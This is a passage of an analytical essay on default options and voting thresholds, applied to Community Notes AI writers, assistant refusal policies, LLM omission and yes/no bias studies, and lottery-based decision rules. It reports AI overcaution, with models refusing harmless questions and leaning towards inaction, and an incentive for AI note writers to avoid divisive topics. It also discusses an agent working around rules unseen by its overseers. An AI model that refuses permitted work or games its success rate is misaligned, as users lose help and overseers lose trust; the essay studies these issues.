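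Most undecided notes seem to have failed because few people rated them rather than because raters disagreed, since 54% had fewer than ten ratings. The default treats a note that half the raters rejected the same as one that hardly anyone read. Absent members also count as noes under the absolute voting rules that legislatures use, but a legislature knows how many members it has.

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been allowed to propose notes, while people still rate them. The largest such system, X's own Community Writer, wrote 41% of the notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of those that became public, so its notes were about one and a half times as likely to become public as everyone else's. It submitted notes on about 37,600 posts across the four main lists of candidate posts, and 9.3% of those posts ended up displaying one of its notes. The 10.4% rate for human writers is not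 comparable because it excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

Before the raters see anything, the system applies several thresholds, each with "no note" as the default. It took in about 683,000 posts from the largest list that month. A first model classified 17% of them as likely to end up with a helpful note. The writers drafted notes for about 77,000, and about 9,000 passed the filters. The raters approved notes on 946. Most of the other posts presumably needed no correction, but a post wrongly rejected at any stage gets no note, and later stages cannot correct the error.

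One of these filters checks that a note's sources match the pictures in the post. If the first check fails, the system runs it three more times and requires all three to pass. The voters here are repeated samples of one model. Li and Hai's work on committees of AI agents suggests that such samples share nearly all their errors, so the extra votes may add little protection against a wrong rejection. Another filter is better founded because it relaxes its standard for posts on which more users have asked for a note, as the jury formula recommends when the prior odds are higher.

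Another model withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. Miller and colleagues explain that volunteers' attention is scarce and that the Community Writer now uses 22% of ratings to produce more than half of the public notes. But AI writers with higher success rates may submit more notes per day, which creates an incentive to avoid subjects that divide raters, even when a correction would be accurate.

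Miller and colleagues mainly defend the principle that users, not the company or an AI, should decide which notes appear. This principle doesn't justify hiding notes by default, since it is equally compatible with showing them unless users object. The best argument for the present default is that a note carries the platform's authority to everyone who sees the post, so a bad note does more damage than a bad reply. Research they cite found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Other work they cite found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, so a misleading post can spread further while a good note stays hidden. The delay benefits the person who posted it and harms the people who believe it.

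### Refusing and stopping

An AI assistant's developer writes down what the model should do in doubtful cases, and this default, rather than a vote, decides whether the assistant answers a question. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which Huang and colleagues used for comparison, favoured whichever answer seemed "cautious and happy to be conservative". Their tests show how this could affect users. The model declined to say whether climate change is real. Asked whether dogfights to the death should be illegal, it said that it did not feel comfortable giving advice on the subject.

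Such a refusal hurts the person who asked, and sometimes people who depend on that person. A harmful answer may also hurt the user or a third party, but it hurts the company too, through bad publicity or a lawsuit. Companies seldom hear from people who gave up and went elsewhere. A developer that considers only the harms it can see will therefore refuse too often, even if it means well.

Suppose a thousand people ask an AI assistant medical questions, and its answers would help 950 of them and harm 50. If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a missing helpful one, and a missing one counts as one unit of harm, then answering everyone does 450 units of harm and refusing everyone does 950. Refusing everyone is better only if more than one question in ten is dangerous. Anyone who wants the assistant to refuse a whole subject by default needs to estimate this proportion, which can't be inferred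 from the subject's importance. A developer can often do better than either policy by having the assistant refuse only the dangerous questions, provided it can recognise them.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is more careful about its default. It contains a short list of things the model must never do, and the model can always obey all of these prohibitions at once by refusing. Refusal is a true default in that narrow area, and the company defends it by pointing out that prohibitions on acting can never conflict with one another, whereas duties to act can. Elsewhere the company argues against defaulting to refusal, because unhelpfulness has downsides and over-caution is a real risk.

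Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models covers AI agents that carry out whole tasks. If a model can finish a task only by working around the rules, it must fail the task. This default disadvantages the person who assigned the task and benefits the people the rules protect. It is easy to defend under the earlier test, which requires a reason to concern the options themselves and still hold if the sides changed places. A failed task is visible, so its owner can do it another way or ask somebody to change the rule. If the model gets around the rule, the owner may never find out, and the problem may go uncorrected.

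The argument is weaker when stopping is harmful. An agent that halts halfway through moving a hospital's records between systems may leave doctors with access to neither. A refusal doesn't help a nurse who asks for the correct dose of an antidote. In such cases "doing nothing" is ambiguous, as it was for the assistant that had already been doing X for a year. The rule has to specify whether the safe state is the half-finished one, the original one, or whatever a person on call decides.

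### An AI that serves everyone

The most ambitious proposals concern a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world on behalf of all humanity. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that such an AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be, to the extent that they would agree. The voters are improved versions of everyone, whose wishes the AI predicts, and the options are that the AI brings about some change or leaves the world alone.

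Yudkowsky gave no number for the threshold, but he wanted blocking an action to take less agreement than starting one. He also wanted the AI to need more agreement the more narrowly it would steer the future. He reasoned that if the AI mispredicts people's improved wishes, a mistaken "stop" leaves them roughly where they were, whereas a mistaken "do this" could impose something they neither understand nor want. This is a better reason for a default than most, because it applies to only one option and doesn't depend on who favours it.

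The case for making inaction the default depends on the present being tolerable. People with a fatal disease that the AI could cure will die if it does not act. If the AI needs 90% agreement among a hundred voters, any 11 of them can keep the cure from the other 89, and those 11 are likely to be people who are content with the present. Rae's objection to unanimity is stronger here because the AI could change much more than a legislature can.

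What happens if people fail to agree also affects what they agree to. Suppose the hundred must bargain over what a very powerful AI will do, and if they fail to agree, a lottery picks one of them and the AI does whatever that person wants. The lottery seems fair in that everyone has the same chance of being picked. Ninety-nine of them would use the AI to give everybody a benefit worth 1, and the hundredth would use it to inflict suffering worth −1,000 on each of the others. The lottery's expected value for each of the ninety-nine is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −9.

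The hundredth member then offers a deal in which the AI hands out the ordinary benefits and inflicts a guaranteed harm of 10 on each of the others. They end up at −9, slightly better than the lottery's −9.01. If the hundredth member cares only about the amount of harm, the deal is exactly as good for him as a 1% chance of inflicting 1,000. Everybody has a reason to accept, although 99 of the hundred find the result appalling. A member who only wanted to be left alone would have had nothing to trade. Critics of proposals to derive an AI's goals from all of humanity have objected that a fallback of this kind gives people bargaining power in proportion to the harm they would like to do.

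If the fallback is that the AI does nothing, the ordinary members get 0 without a deal and will refuse anything worse, so the hundredth member has no leverage left. People who are content with the status quo gain leverage instead, because they can ask for a large share of the gains in return for their consent. This is less bad, but it is still an advantage that no one voted to give them. Splitting the AI's benefits equally if talks fail would avoid both problems, but people would first have to agree on what counts as an equal split and on a procedure for settling disagreements about it.

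A default of inaction can also make people hurry. Suppose that launching such an AI takes a resolution of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto, and that all five governments currently support the same design. They would like another ten years to look for flaws in it. But if a movement with different aims came to power in any of the five countries, the others could no longer launch their design. Every year of testing therefore risks losing the agreement, and the governments may decide to launch before the tests are finished.

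## How AI models respond when the default is reversed

Simple majority treats both options the same, but the procedure as a whole can still favor the status quo if some voters do. Suppose 100 AI models vote on whether an assistant should start doing X. Thirty of them answer "no" to any proposed change, and the other 70 vote on the merits. X then needs 51 of those 70 votes, or 73%, to win. If the assistant already does X and the models vote on whether it should stop, the ban needs the same 73%.

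### Four ways to ask one question

Researchers test for such a lean by keeping the two outcomes fixed and reversing which one happens if nobody acts. A model that judges by outcomes should then reverse its answer. Take the questions "The assistant refuses to do X. Should it start?" and "The assistant does X. Should it stop?" A model that favours X answers yes and then no, and a model that opposes X answers no and then yes. A model that answers no both times keeps the ban in one case and the permission in the other. Either it prefers to leave things alone or it prefers the word "no". Rewording the questions separates these two preferences:

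| The assistant now | Question | Model that favours X | Model that prefers inaction | Model that prefers the word "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refuses X | Should it start doing X? | yes | no | no |
| refuses X | Should it go on refusing? | no | yes | no |
| does X | Should it stop doing X? | no | no | no |
| does X | Should it go on doing X? | yes | yes | no |

The last two columns differ only on questions about whether to "go on", so a test must include such questions to distinguish the two kinds of model.

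Omission bias is a preference for inaction in which people judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*), which date from 2023 and 2024. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

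The default affected the models' answers even more in questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

Cheung and colleagues then reworded the dilemmas for a second study with 474 people and found that most of the models also tended to answer "no". A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, gave the same result. According to 404 Media, the gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

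Both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it is consistent with developers' incentive to make their models too cautious.

### 218 mirrored dilemmas

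In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, called OMIT, on the same principle. They took 680 dilemmas with no clearly right answer from an earlier collection and had a language model rewrite each one in two versions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether the driver will tell the friend to kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second.

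Several rules keep the two versions comparable. Both have the same people and the same two outcomes, and the action in the second version is ready to happen but still reversible. The person about to act is never the decision-maker's superior, because the decision-maker might then say "no" out of obedience.

The scoring separates bias from moral disagreement. A model that wants the deer killed answers yes to the first question and no to the second, and a model that wants it left alive does the reverse. Both count as consistent, so neither moral position scores better. Answering no to both questions counts as omission bias, and answering yes to both counts as action bias.

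To find dilemmas that divide moral theories, Lee and colleagues told a model to answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept a pair if at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. This left 218 of the 657 usable pairs. The tested models then answered without an assigned role.

Lee and colleagues tested eight models in their main experiment and five more in a supplement. The models range from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, released in 2024, to Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.3, released in 2026.

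| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 72% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
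| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

*Share of the 218 pairs. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the larger model was less biased than the smaller one. A model with little omission bias can still be non-neutral. Gemini 2.0 Flash seldom answered no to both questions in a pair, but it answered yes to both in almost a quarter of the pairs, so a panel of such models would favour change.

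The method of selection raises these figures. The eight main models answered "no" twice in an average of 30% of the selected pairs, but in only 17% of a random sample of all usable pairs. The higher figure is still the relevant one for voting, since groups tend to vote on questions that divide them. A more serious limitation is that inaction always means answering "no" in OMIT. The test has no "go on" questions, where "yes" would mean inaction, so part of what it counts as omission bias may be a bias toward the word "no".

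Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias in the eight main models:

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| reason step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| state a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| answer, imagine the reversed default, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

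Asking a model to imagine the reversed default nearly doubled the omission bias. In Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 6% to 68%. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that commits to inaction early uses its later reasoning to defend that choice. This is plausible, since both prompts that worsened the bias began by asking for a tentative answer. But they did not test the imagined reversal without a tentative answer, so the exercise itself may worsen the bias. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, although an increase in double yeses offset half of the reduction in double noes. Asking the reversed question in a separate conversation and comparing the two answers is safer.

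A test that never reverses the default can give a different impression. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, August 2025) gave 14 models from that year 27 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. It paired each version with ten different instructions, such as to reason as a utilitarian or to put family first, for a total of 3,780 decisions. In the original problem, where pulling the lever saves five people and kills one, every model pulled it, compared with 73% of the 15 million people who had voted online. Every model also pulled it when that meant sacrificing itself, which only 38% of people did.

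Instructions to be altruistic, fair or virtuous made these models intervene often and brought them close to the human majority, while instructions about kinship, law or self-interest led them to diverge from it. The models clearly don't always prefer inaction, but "yes" always meant pulling the lever, so the experiment cannot show how much the default influenced them. A version with the default reversed would send the trolley towards the one person, with a lever that diverts it to the five.

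### "Yes", "no" and "should not" in newer models

Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same tendency in AI models and found that they tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

The choice of default can determine whether an AI agent acts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) reports on 16 models that judged whether a proposed action was wise and, separately, whether it was unwise. Some models called the action wise in 15% to 20% of cases and unwise in 9% to 26%, apart from one "unwise" result of 43%. Such a model will seldom act under a rule that requires it to call the action wise, but will act most of the time under a rule that blocks only actions it calls unwise. Other models, including three from Google's Gemma family, were cautious under both wordings.

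Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to agree or disagree that someone should do something, and then that they should not. The score is the sum of the two agreement rates minus one, so a coherent model scores 0. The score is negative if a model rejects both statements too often and positive if it accepts both too often. The average was −0.54 for four small open-weight models, −0.08 for the American commercial models and +0.16 for the Chinese ones.

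The American average hides large swings on individual dilemmas. In one, a repairman could pay for his daughter's surgery by robbing a store. The American models agreed 40% of the time with the statement that he should rob it, but disagreed 98% of the time with the statement that he should not. Rejecting both statements is coherent if the robbery is permitted but not required, but human coders found this kind of view in only one of 198 responses. They also found that forced answers exaggerate support, since 39 of the 102 responses counted as backing an action did not really back it.

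Huang (2026) tested the newest models in these studies. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports 1.35 million answers to twenty moral dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each question was either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", with either "yes" or "no" printed first. Huang measured how often a model supported a course of action when doing so required a "yes", minus how often it did when doing so required a "no". A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1.

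Claude Sonnet 4.5, without step-by-step reasoning, scored −0.91 when "yes" came first and −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum of these scores, −0.70, measures its bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever answer comes last. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting things. Its double noes in OMIT may therefore come more from a bias towards the word "no" than from a preference for inaction.

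GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had the opposite problem. It scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, so it would pass an audit that used yes/no questions. But with neutral labels, it leaned +0.42 on the same scale towards affirming whatever the question proposed. More reasoning reduced this to +0.22. Claude Opus 5 leaned only slightly when it reasoned at length, but clearly when it did not reason. So newer models are not reliably more neutral, and a test has to vary the labels as well as the wording.

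Huang found that these leans matter most when a model is nearly undecided and disappear when its view is firm. A supermajority threshold likewise changes the outcome only of close votes. A panel of models with the same lean would therefore show it on close questions, where a neutral rule matters most, and adding more models with that lean would not cancel it.

One remedy is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. In Huang's test, the results of this method matched separate ratings of each option on a numerical scale. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers and disagreed only about whether the rest took a side. Elkins and Chun found a stronger form of this weakness, since their classifying model never recorded an answer as uncertain or as a refusal. People should therefore check the answers that may be abstentions.

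### The order of two answers

Developers also use AI models as judges that compare two answers, for example to rank competing models. Such a judge may favour an answer because of its position or label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' choices changed when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". There is no standard correction because the direction of the bias varies. In Huang's yes/no questions, both Gemini models leaned towards the answer printed first, while the Claude models with a sizeable lean favoured the one printed last. The same model could lean the other way when the labels changed.

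A common remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and declare a tie if the verdicts differ. This procedure is neutral between the two positions because swapping the answers produces the same two questions. It works like a symmetric supermajority rule with two voters who must agree, so it can also fail to pick a winner.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. If the judge sees the answers once, in a random order, it is right 70% of the time. If it sees both orders and the two verdicts are independent, the better answer wins 48% of the time. Errors fall from 30% to 8%, but the verdicts disagree in the other 44% of comparisons, which are ties.

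The size of a judge's lean toward one position sets a minimum for the share of ties. If a judge chooses an answer 33 percentage points less often when it comes first, at least 33% of its comparisons must end in a tie. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of that size in Huang's experiment. Reasoning at length reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's lean from 13 points to 2, which would allow far fewer ties. These figures measure the effect of the printed order of "yes" and "no", and a judge that compares two long answers may lean more or less.

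Reversing the order of the options doesn't remove other biases. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured models' answers in several languages and found that models still favored a term named in the question after the options were reversed. Every combination of model and language leaned towards "no" when the question was plain, but the lean reversed in 19 of 48 combinations when the question contained a negation. Similarly, a judge that prefers long answers will choose the longer one in both orders, and its choice will be counted as a clear win.

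### Scoring an AI system for neutrality

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) treat a whole AI system as a voting rule that takes a user's request and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in the result, and returns an output. They adapt several properties from social choice theory, including anonymity, respect for unanimous and majority preferences, and the requirement that nobody does worse by stating a preference. They propose to score a property by counting how often a system violates it in a set of test cases. They don't include neutrality, but it would fit this method well.

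A tester could give the system a set of opinions about X, then rewrite every opinion as its opposite and run the system again. The system passes if the result is reversed. When the outputs vary from run to run, the tester can compare how often X wins under the original opinions with how often it loses under the reversed ones. This test would have exposed the lopsided special case in the consensus-statement prompt described earlier. Each case would need several wordings and orders to separate the system's default from the model's bias toward certain words.

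Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone's opinions. A neutrality score would detect a system that always allows X, because reversing the opinions would not change its answer, but it would miss one that tosses a coin. The tester therefore also has to check that the system responds to the opinions.

The score depends heavily on the choice of test cases. The two-thirds rule violates neutrality only when X gets 34 to 66 votes, so testing only counts between 40 and 60 will find a violation every time, while testing only counts of 70 or more will find none. Reporting the violations for each count is therefore better than giving a single average. Such a report can also confirm that the system correctly applies the two-thirds rule for a group that has deliberately chosen it. Violations should then occur at every count from 34 to 66 and at no others,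 with X losing each time.

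## Ways to decide without a protected option

The symmetric two-thirds rule passes any reversal test, but it gives no decision at counts from 34 to 66, and the assistant will still either do X or refuse. Rae, whom Goodin and List quote, challenges readers to postpone a decision on the legality of abortion in a way they could explain to a pregnant woman. Goodin and List also cite Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, in which a candidate needed the votes of more than half of all registered voters. Turnout was low, so many constituencies elected nobody. The empty seats helped the Communist Party and the old ruling class, whose candidates had won elsewhere.

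Goodin and List distinguish three ways to settle a tie: favour one of the options, favour one of the voters, or hand the question to a separate procedure. Favouring one of the options gives the hundred a protected option again, because a symmetric rule that turns every tie into a ban is an ordinary supermajority rule.

### Favouring a voter

Suppose Ann decides whenever neither side has 67 votes. The combined rule is neutral, never ties and is positively responsive, so it breaks only one of May's conditions, anonymity. It breaks anonymity badly, because Ann needs 33 allies to win while her opponents need 67 votes. She has as much power as if she had 34 votes and everyone else had one. Her 33 extra votes match the number that an ordinary two-thirds rule in effect gives the ban.

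Goodin and List find few real cases. The closest are the US vice-president, who votes in the Senate only when the senators are equally divided, and the Speaker of the House, who by convention votes only to settle a tie. If Ann decided only at 50 to 50, she would have one extra vote instead of 33.

A group can avoid protecting either option by consulting people in turn. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* gives the example of seven professors choosing between two job candidates. The department asks its two full professors first and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it asks the two associate professors, and if they also disagree, it asks two of the three assistant professors. If those two disagree, the third decides. The result is the same as in a vote where each rank has twice the weight of the one below, but most of the department often doesn't have to assess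 the candidates.

Every neutral rule that always produces a winner and never gives anyone a reason to vote against their own view can be written as a sequence of groups, where the first group whose members all agree decides. The last group is always a single person, but that person need not have more power than the others. For example, if Ann and Ben vote first and Cleo decides when they disagree, the rule is simple majority among the three.

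### Favouring another decision-maker

Goodin and List model their third way on an appeals court, which lets the lower court's ruling stand when its judges split evenly. In 2016, the US Supreme Court divided four to four over a programme to shield millions of immigrants from deportation. The lower court had blocked the programme, so it stayed blocked. If the lower court had upheld it, the same vote would have let it go ahead.

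Brian Barry and Russell Hardin said that this practice violates neutrality. Goodin and List reply that it favours a particular decision-maker, not a particular outcome. The practice also preserves anonymity among the appeal judges, since the lower court is not one of them. Goodin and List add that a second body has reasons for its decision, which people can debate, whereas a default takes effect automatically.

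The reply works as long as nobody can predict what the second body will decide. Suppose the hundred voters refer their ties to a health official. If each voter has a 60% chance of favouring X, neither side reaches 67 votes about 91% of the time. The official then decides, and can overrule as many as 66 voters. If the public will blame the official for harmful advice but never for failing to answer, the official will tend to refuse. The group would then have a default ban that it never chose.

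### Leaving the question to lower levels

Goodin and List prefer to let each lower level decide for itself when neither option gets its supermajority at the higher level, in line with the European Union's principle of subsidiarity. They cite the US welfare reform of 1996, which invited the states to write different rules. In 1997 the Supreme Court found no constitutional right to assisted suicide, but later that year it declined to hear a challenge to Oregon's law permitting it, which left the matter to the states.

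Letting each region decide for itself can satisfy more people than a single decision for everyone. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly among ten regions. In six regions, eight of the ten voters favour X, and in the other four, only three do, so X has 60 supporters in all. If each region decides by simple majority, 48 supporters and 28 opponents get their way, 76 people in total. Allowing X everywhere would satisfy 60 people, and forbidding it everywhere would satisfy 40.

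The benefit depends on opinion differing between regions. If six of the ten people in every region favour X, every region allows it, and the 40 opponents lose to a simple majority. Subsidiarity also has a protected option, which is letting policy vary from place to place. People who want one rule everywhere, whether it allows or bans X, need 67 votes to get it.

The lowest level is the individual user. Users can sensibly decide whether the assistant should give them advice about their own sunburn. But suppose X is making realistic fake pictures of real people, and the 40 opponents fear appearing in them. If each user decides, the assistant will make such pictures as soon as one person in the hundred asks, just as if permission required one vote and a ban required all hundred. Leaving X to users therefore amounts to permission whenever other people bear the effects. The decision has to be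 made at a level that includes most of those people, and for pictures of strangers that may be the level at which people have just failed to agree.

### Inferring an answer from agreed propositions

Goodin and List also propose that judges infer the answer from what a supermajority has already accepted. For example, a legislature that assigns duties to a Bureau of the Census has in effect agreed that the bureau should exist, even if no statute creates it.

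Suppose 99 of the hundred, in three groups of 33, vote on whether the assistant may explain how two drugs interact (X). They also vote on whether it may pass on anything printed in a medicine's leaflet, and on whether, if it may do that, it may do X.

| Voters | May quote leaflets | If so, may do X | May do X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | yes | yes | yes |
| 33 | yes | no | no |
| 33 | no | yes | no |
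| Votes in favour | 66 | 66 | 33 |

Each voter is consistent, yet 66 accept each premise and 66 reject the conclusion. A judge who relied on the premises would allow what two thirds of the voters want to forbid. Since 66 is exactly two thirds of 99, the threshold has to be higher than two thirds to prevent this.

With all hundred people and a threshold of 67, the contradiction cannot arise. If 67 people accept each premise, at most 33 reject each one, so at least 34 accept both. If those 34 are consistent, they also accept X. That leaves at most 66 opponents of X, one fewer than the number needed to forbid it.

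In general, each proposition needs the support of more than (s − 1)/s of the voters, where s is the number of propositions, including the links between them and the conclusion. The requirement soon approaches unanimity:

| Propositions involved | Votes each needs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 8 | 88 |
| 20 | 96 |
| 50 | 99 |

*When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) shows that the total number of propositions can overstate the difficulty. The difficulty depends on the size of the largest set that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent if any one member is dropped. Suppose such a set has k members and more than (k − 1)/k of the voters support each one. Then fewer than 1/k of the voters reject any given member, so at least one voter accepts them all and holds contradictory beliefs. If every voter is consistent, no such set can have this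 much support for each of its members.

A moderate threshold is thus enough for a constitution with 75 unrelated principles. But an AI's principles about honesty, privacy, helpfulness and harm often apply to the same request. The constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project put to the public had a cut-off of about 85% agreement when both groups of voters agreed at the same rate, which is enough for inferences involving up to six propositions.

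A high threshold also removes an opportunity to manipulate the outcome by choosing the order of votes. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* proves that this order can change the outcome when a group's earlier decisions constrain later ones. If the 99 voters decide by simple majority and vote on the two premises first, they are committed to allowing X. If they vote on X first, they forbid it, and after accepting the first premise they must reject the second. When the threshold is high enough to prevent accepted propositions from contradicting one another, the order no longer matters.

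However, this guarantee only prevents a judge from contradicting 67 voters. A judge could still allow X against the wishes of 66. List points out that only unanimity ensures that a group supports everything its decisions imply. Goodin and List also let judges use a link that the legislators "presumably would" accept, which leaves the judges a good deal of discretion. An AI model that applies written principles to a new request exercises that discretion itself, so inference favours whoever trained it.

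### Drawing lots

Lottery voting, in which one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome, goes back to Amar's (1984) plan for electing legislators. A candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning.

The lottery is anonymous and neutral, since the chances depend only on the number of votes on each side and reversing every vote swaps them. It is also responsive in a weaker sense than May's, since each extra vote raises an option's chance of winning, by one percentage point in a group of a hundred. It violates only May's first condition, which requires one result for every profile of votes.

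The hundred could keep the symmetric rule and draw lots only when neither side has 67 votes. They might toss a coin, draw one ballot, or draw a panel of 25 of their own members to decide by simple majority. If the panel's members vote as they did before, these are the chances that X is allowed:

| Votes for X | Coin toss | One ballot | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 34 | 50% | 34% | 3% |
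| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 66 | 50% | 66% | 97% |
| 67 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The coin toss gives a minority the strongest reason to refuse agreement. When X has 67 supporters, its 33 opponents need only one more person to turn certain defeat into an even chance. *Towards a New Democracy* describes the extreme case, a parliament that seeks a consensus and tosses a coin if it can't reach one. A single dissenter can reject every compromise and still have a 50% chance of getting what they want. Drawing a ballot reduces the reward for holding out, and drawing a panel nearly removes it. The group can choose any panel size from one member, which is lottery voting, to all 100, which is simple majority.

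A panel can also hear evidence and change its mind, as citizens' assemblies do. Drawing one fairly is hard because many of the people invited decline. According to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), an existing method makes the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible, but it may choose among so few panels that certain people are almost always selected together. The paper proposes making the draw as random as the panel's composition requirements allow.

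Saunders thinks lottery voting suits conflicts of interest in which no option is terrible, but not disputes about facts. The jury model supports him on disputes about facts. If each of the hundred voters is right 60% of the time about whether X is safe, a ballot drawn at random is also right 60% of the time, while a simple majority is right about 97% of the time.

A lottery has a further advantage when interests conflict. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, observe that supporters of the status quo can block a consensus indefinitely, and that if the fallback is a majority vote, the majority can wait for that vote. They argue that methods using chance can share power in proportion to each group's size and still encourage consensus.

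Suppose 60 voters want X allowed and 40 want it banned. Each voter values their preferred outcome at 1, the opposite at 0 and permission with a warning label at 0.8. If the fallback is to enact a randomly drawn ballot, supporters expect 0.6 and opponents 0.4, so both sides prefer the warning label. Under simple majority, supporters have no reason to compromise because they can get 1. The same is true of opponents under a two-thirds rule with a ban as the default.

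*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for finding a compromise. It samples possible statements and voters' opinions until it has a statement in or near the veto core, the set of statements that no group is large enough to block.

### Lotteries inside an AI model

An AI model that answers some requests at random can carry out a lottery. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that answers each request as one randomly drawn person would. They prove that nobody can expect a better result by misreporting their preferences, and that if everyone has the same preferences, the model follows them. A developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model can match the lottery's expected effect on everyone as closely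 as the developer likes.

If a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way, the lottery will usually go against the few. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss, compared with the best outcome, has no upper limit. In data on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and AI answers, they found that the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit, because preferences did not follow this pattern.

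Their proofs assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers. On the same assumption, they show that ordinary training on people's comparisons of answers already works, in expectation, like drawing one of the people who supplied the comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when two answers have almost equal support, such training instead makes the model always give the slightly more popular one. The results differ because the first describes a model that reproduces the proportions in the data, and the second describes a model further trained to maximise its score, which turns any lead into certainty. Kim and colleagues propose a method that keeps each answer's probability roughly in line with the share of people who prefer it.

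For permissions, the developer also has to decide when to draw. If the assistant draws a new ballot for each request and 60 of the hundred voters favour X, a user who asks three times has about a 94% chance of getting X at least once. Drawing once and applying the result to everyone for a year prevents this, but the 40 opponents may get nothing that year.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) spreads the wins over many decisions, so that fairness to minorities doesn't require leaving any single decision to chance. It looks for one scoring rule that agrees with each type of voter on at least their share of the comparisons. If 40 of the hundred voters share the same views, the rule should agree with them on at least 40% of the pairs the AI has to rank. A majority can still lose on a particular question.

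### Provisional decisions

The hundred could also accept an answer for a year and fix the date of the next vote. Rae warns about this in his passage on postponed decisions, where he counts "provisional" control as a very real outcome and mentions the Greek colonels, who seized power in 1967 and kept it for seven years. A fixed date helps only if the expiring answer has no advantage on that date. If a permission becomes a ban unless 67 people renew it, the ban is still a protected option. To avoid protecting either option, the group has to vote again under the symmetric rule and, if it ties again, draw lots again.

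If voters always split 60 to 40 in favor of X and one ballot is drawn at random each year to decide, the assistant would do X in about six years out of ten. The chance that the 40 opponents would lose every draw for ten years is about 0.6%. Each vote satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and each extra supporter raises the chance of X.

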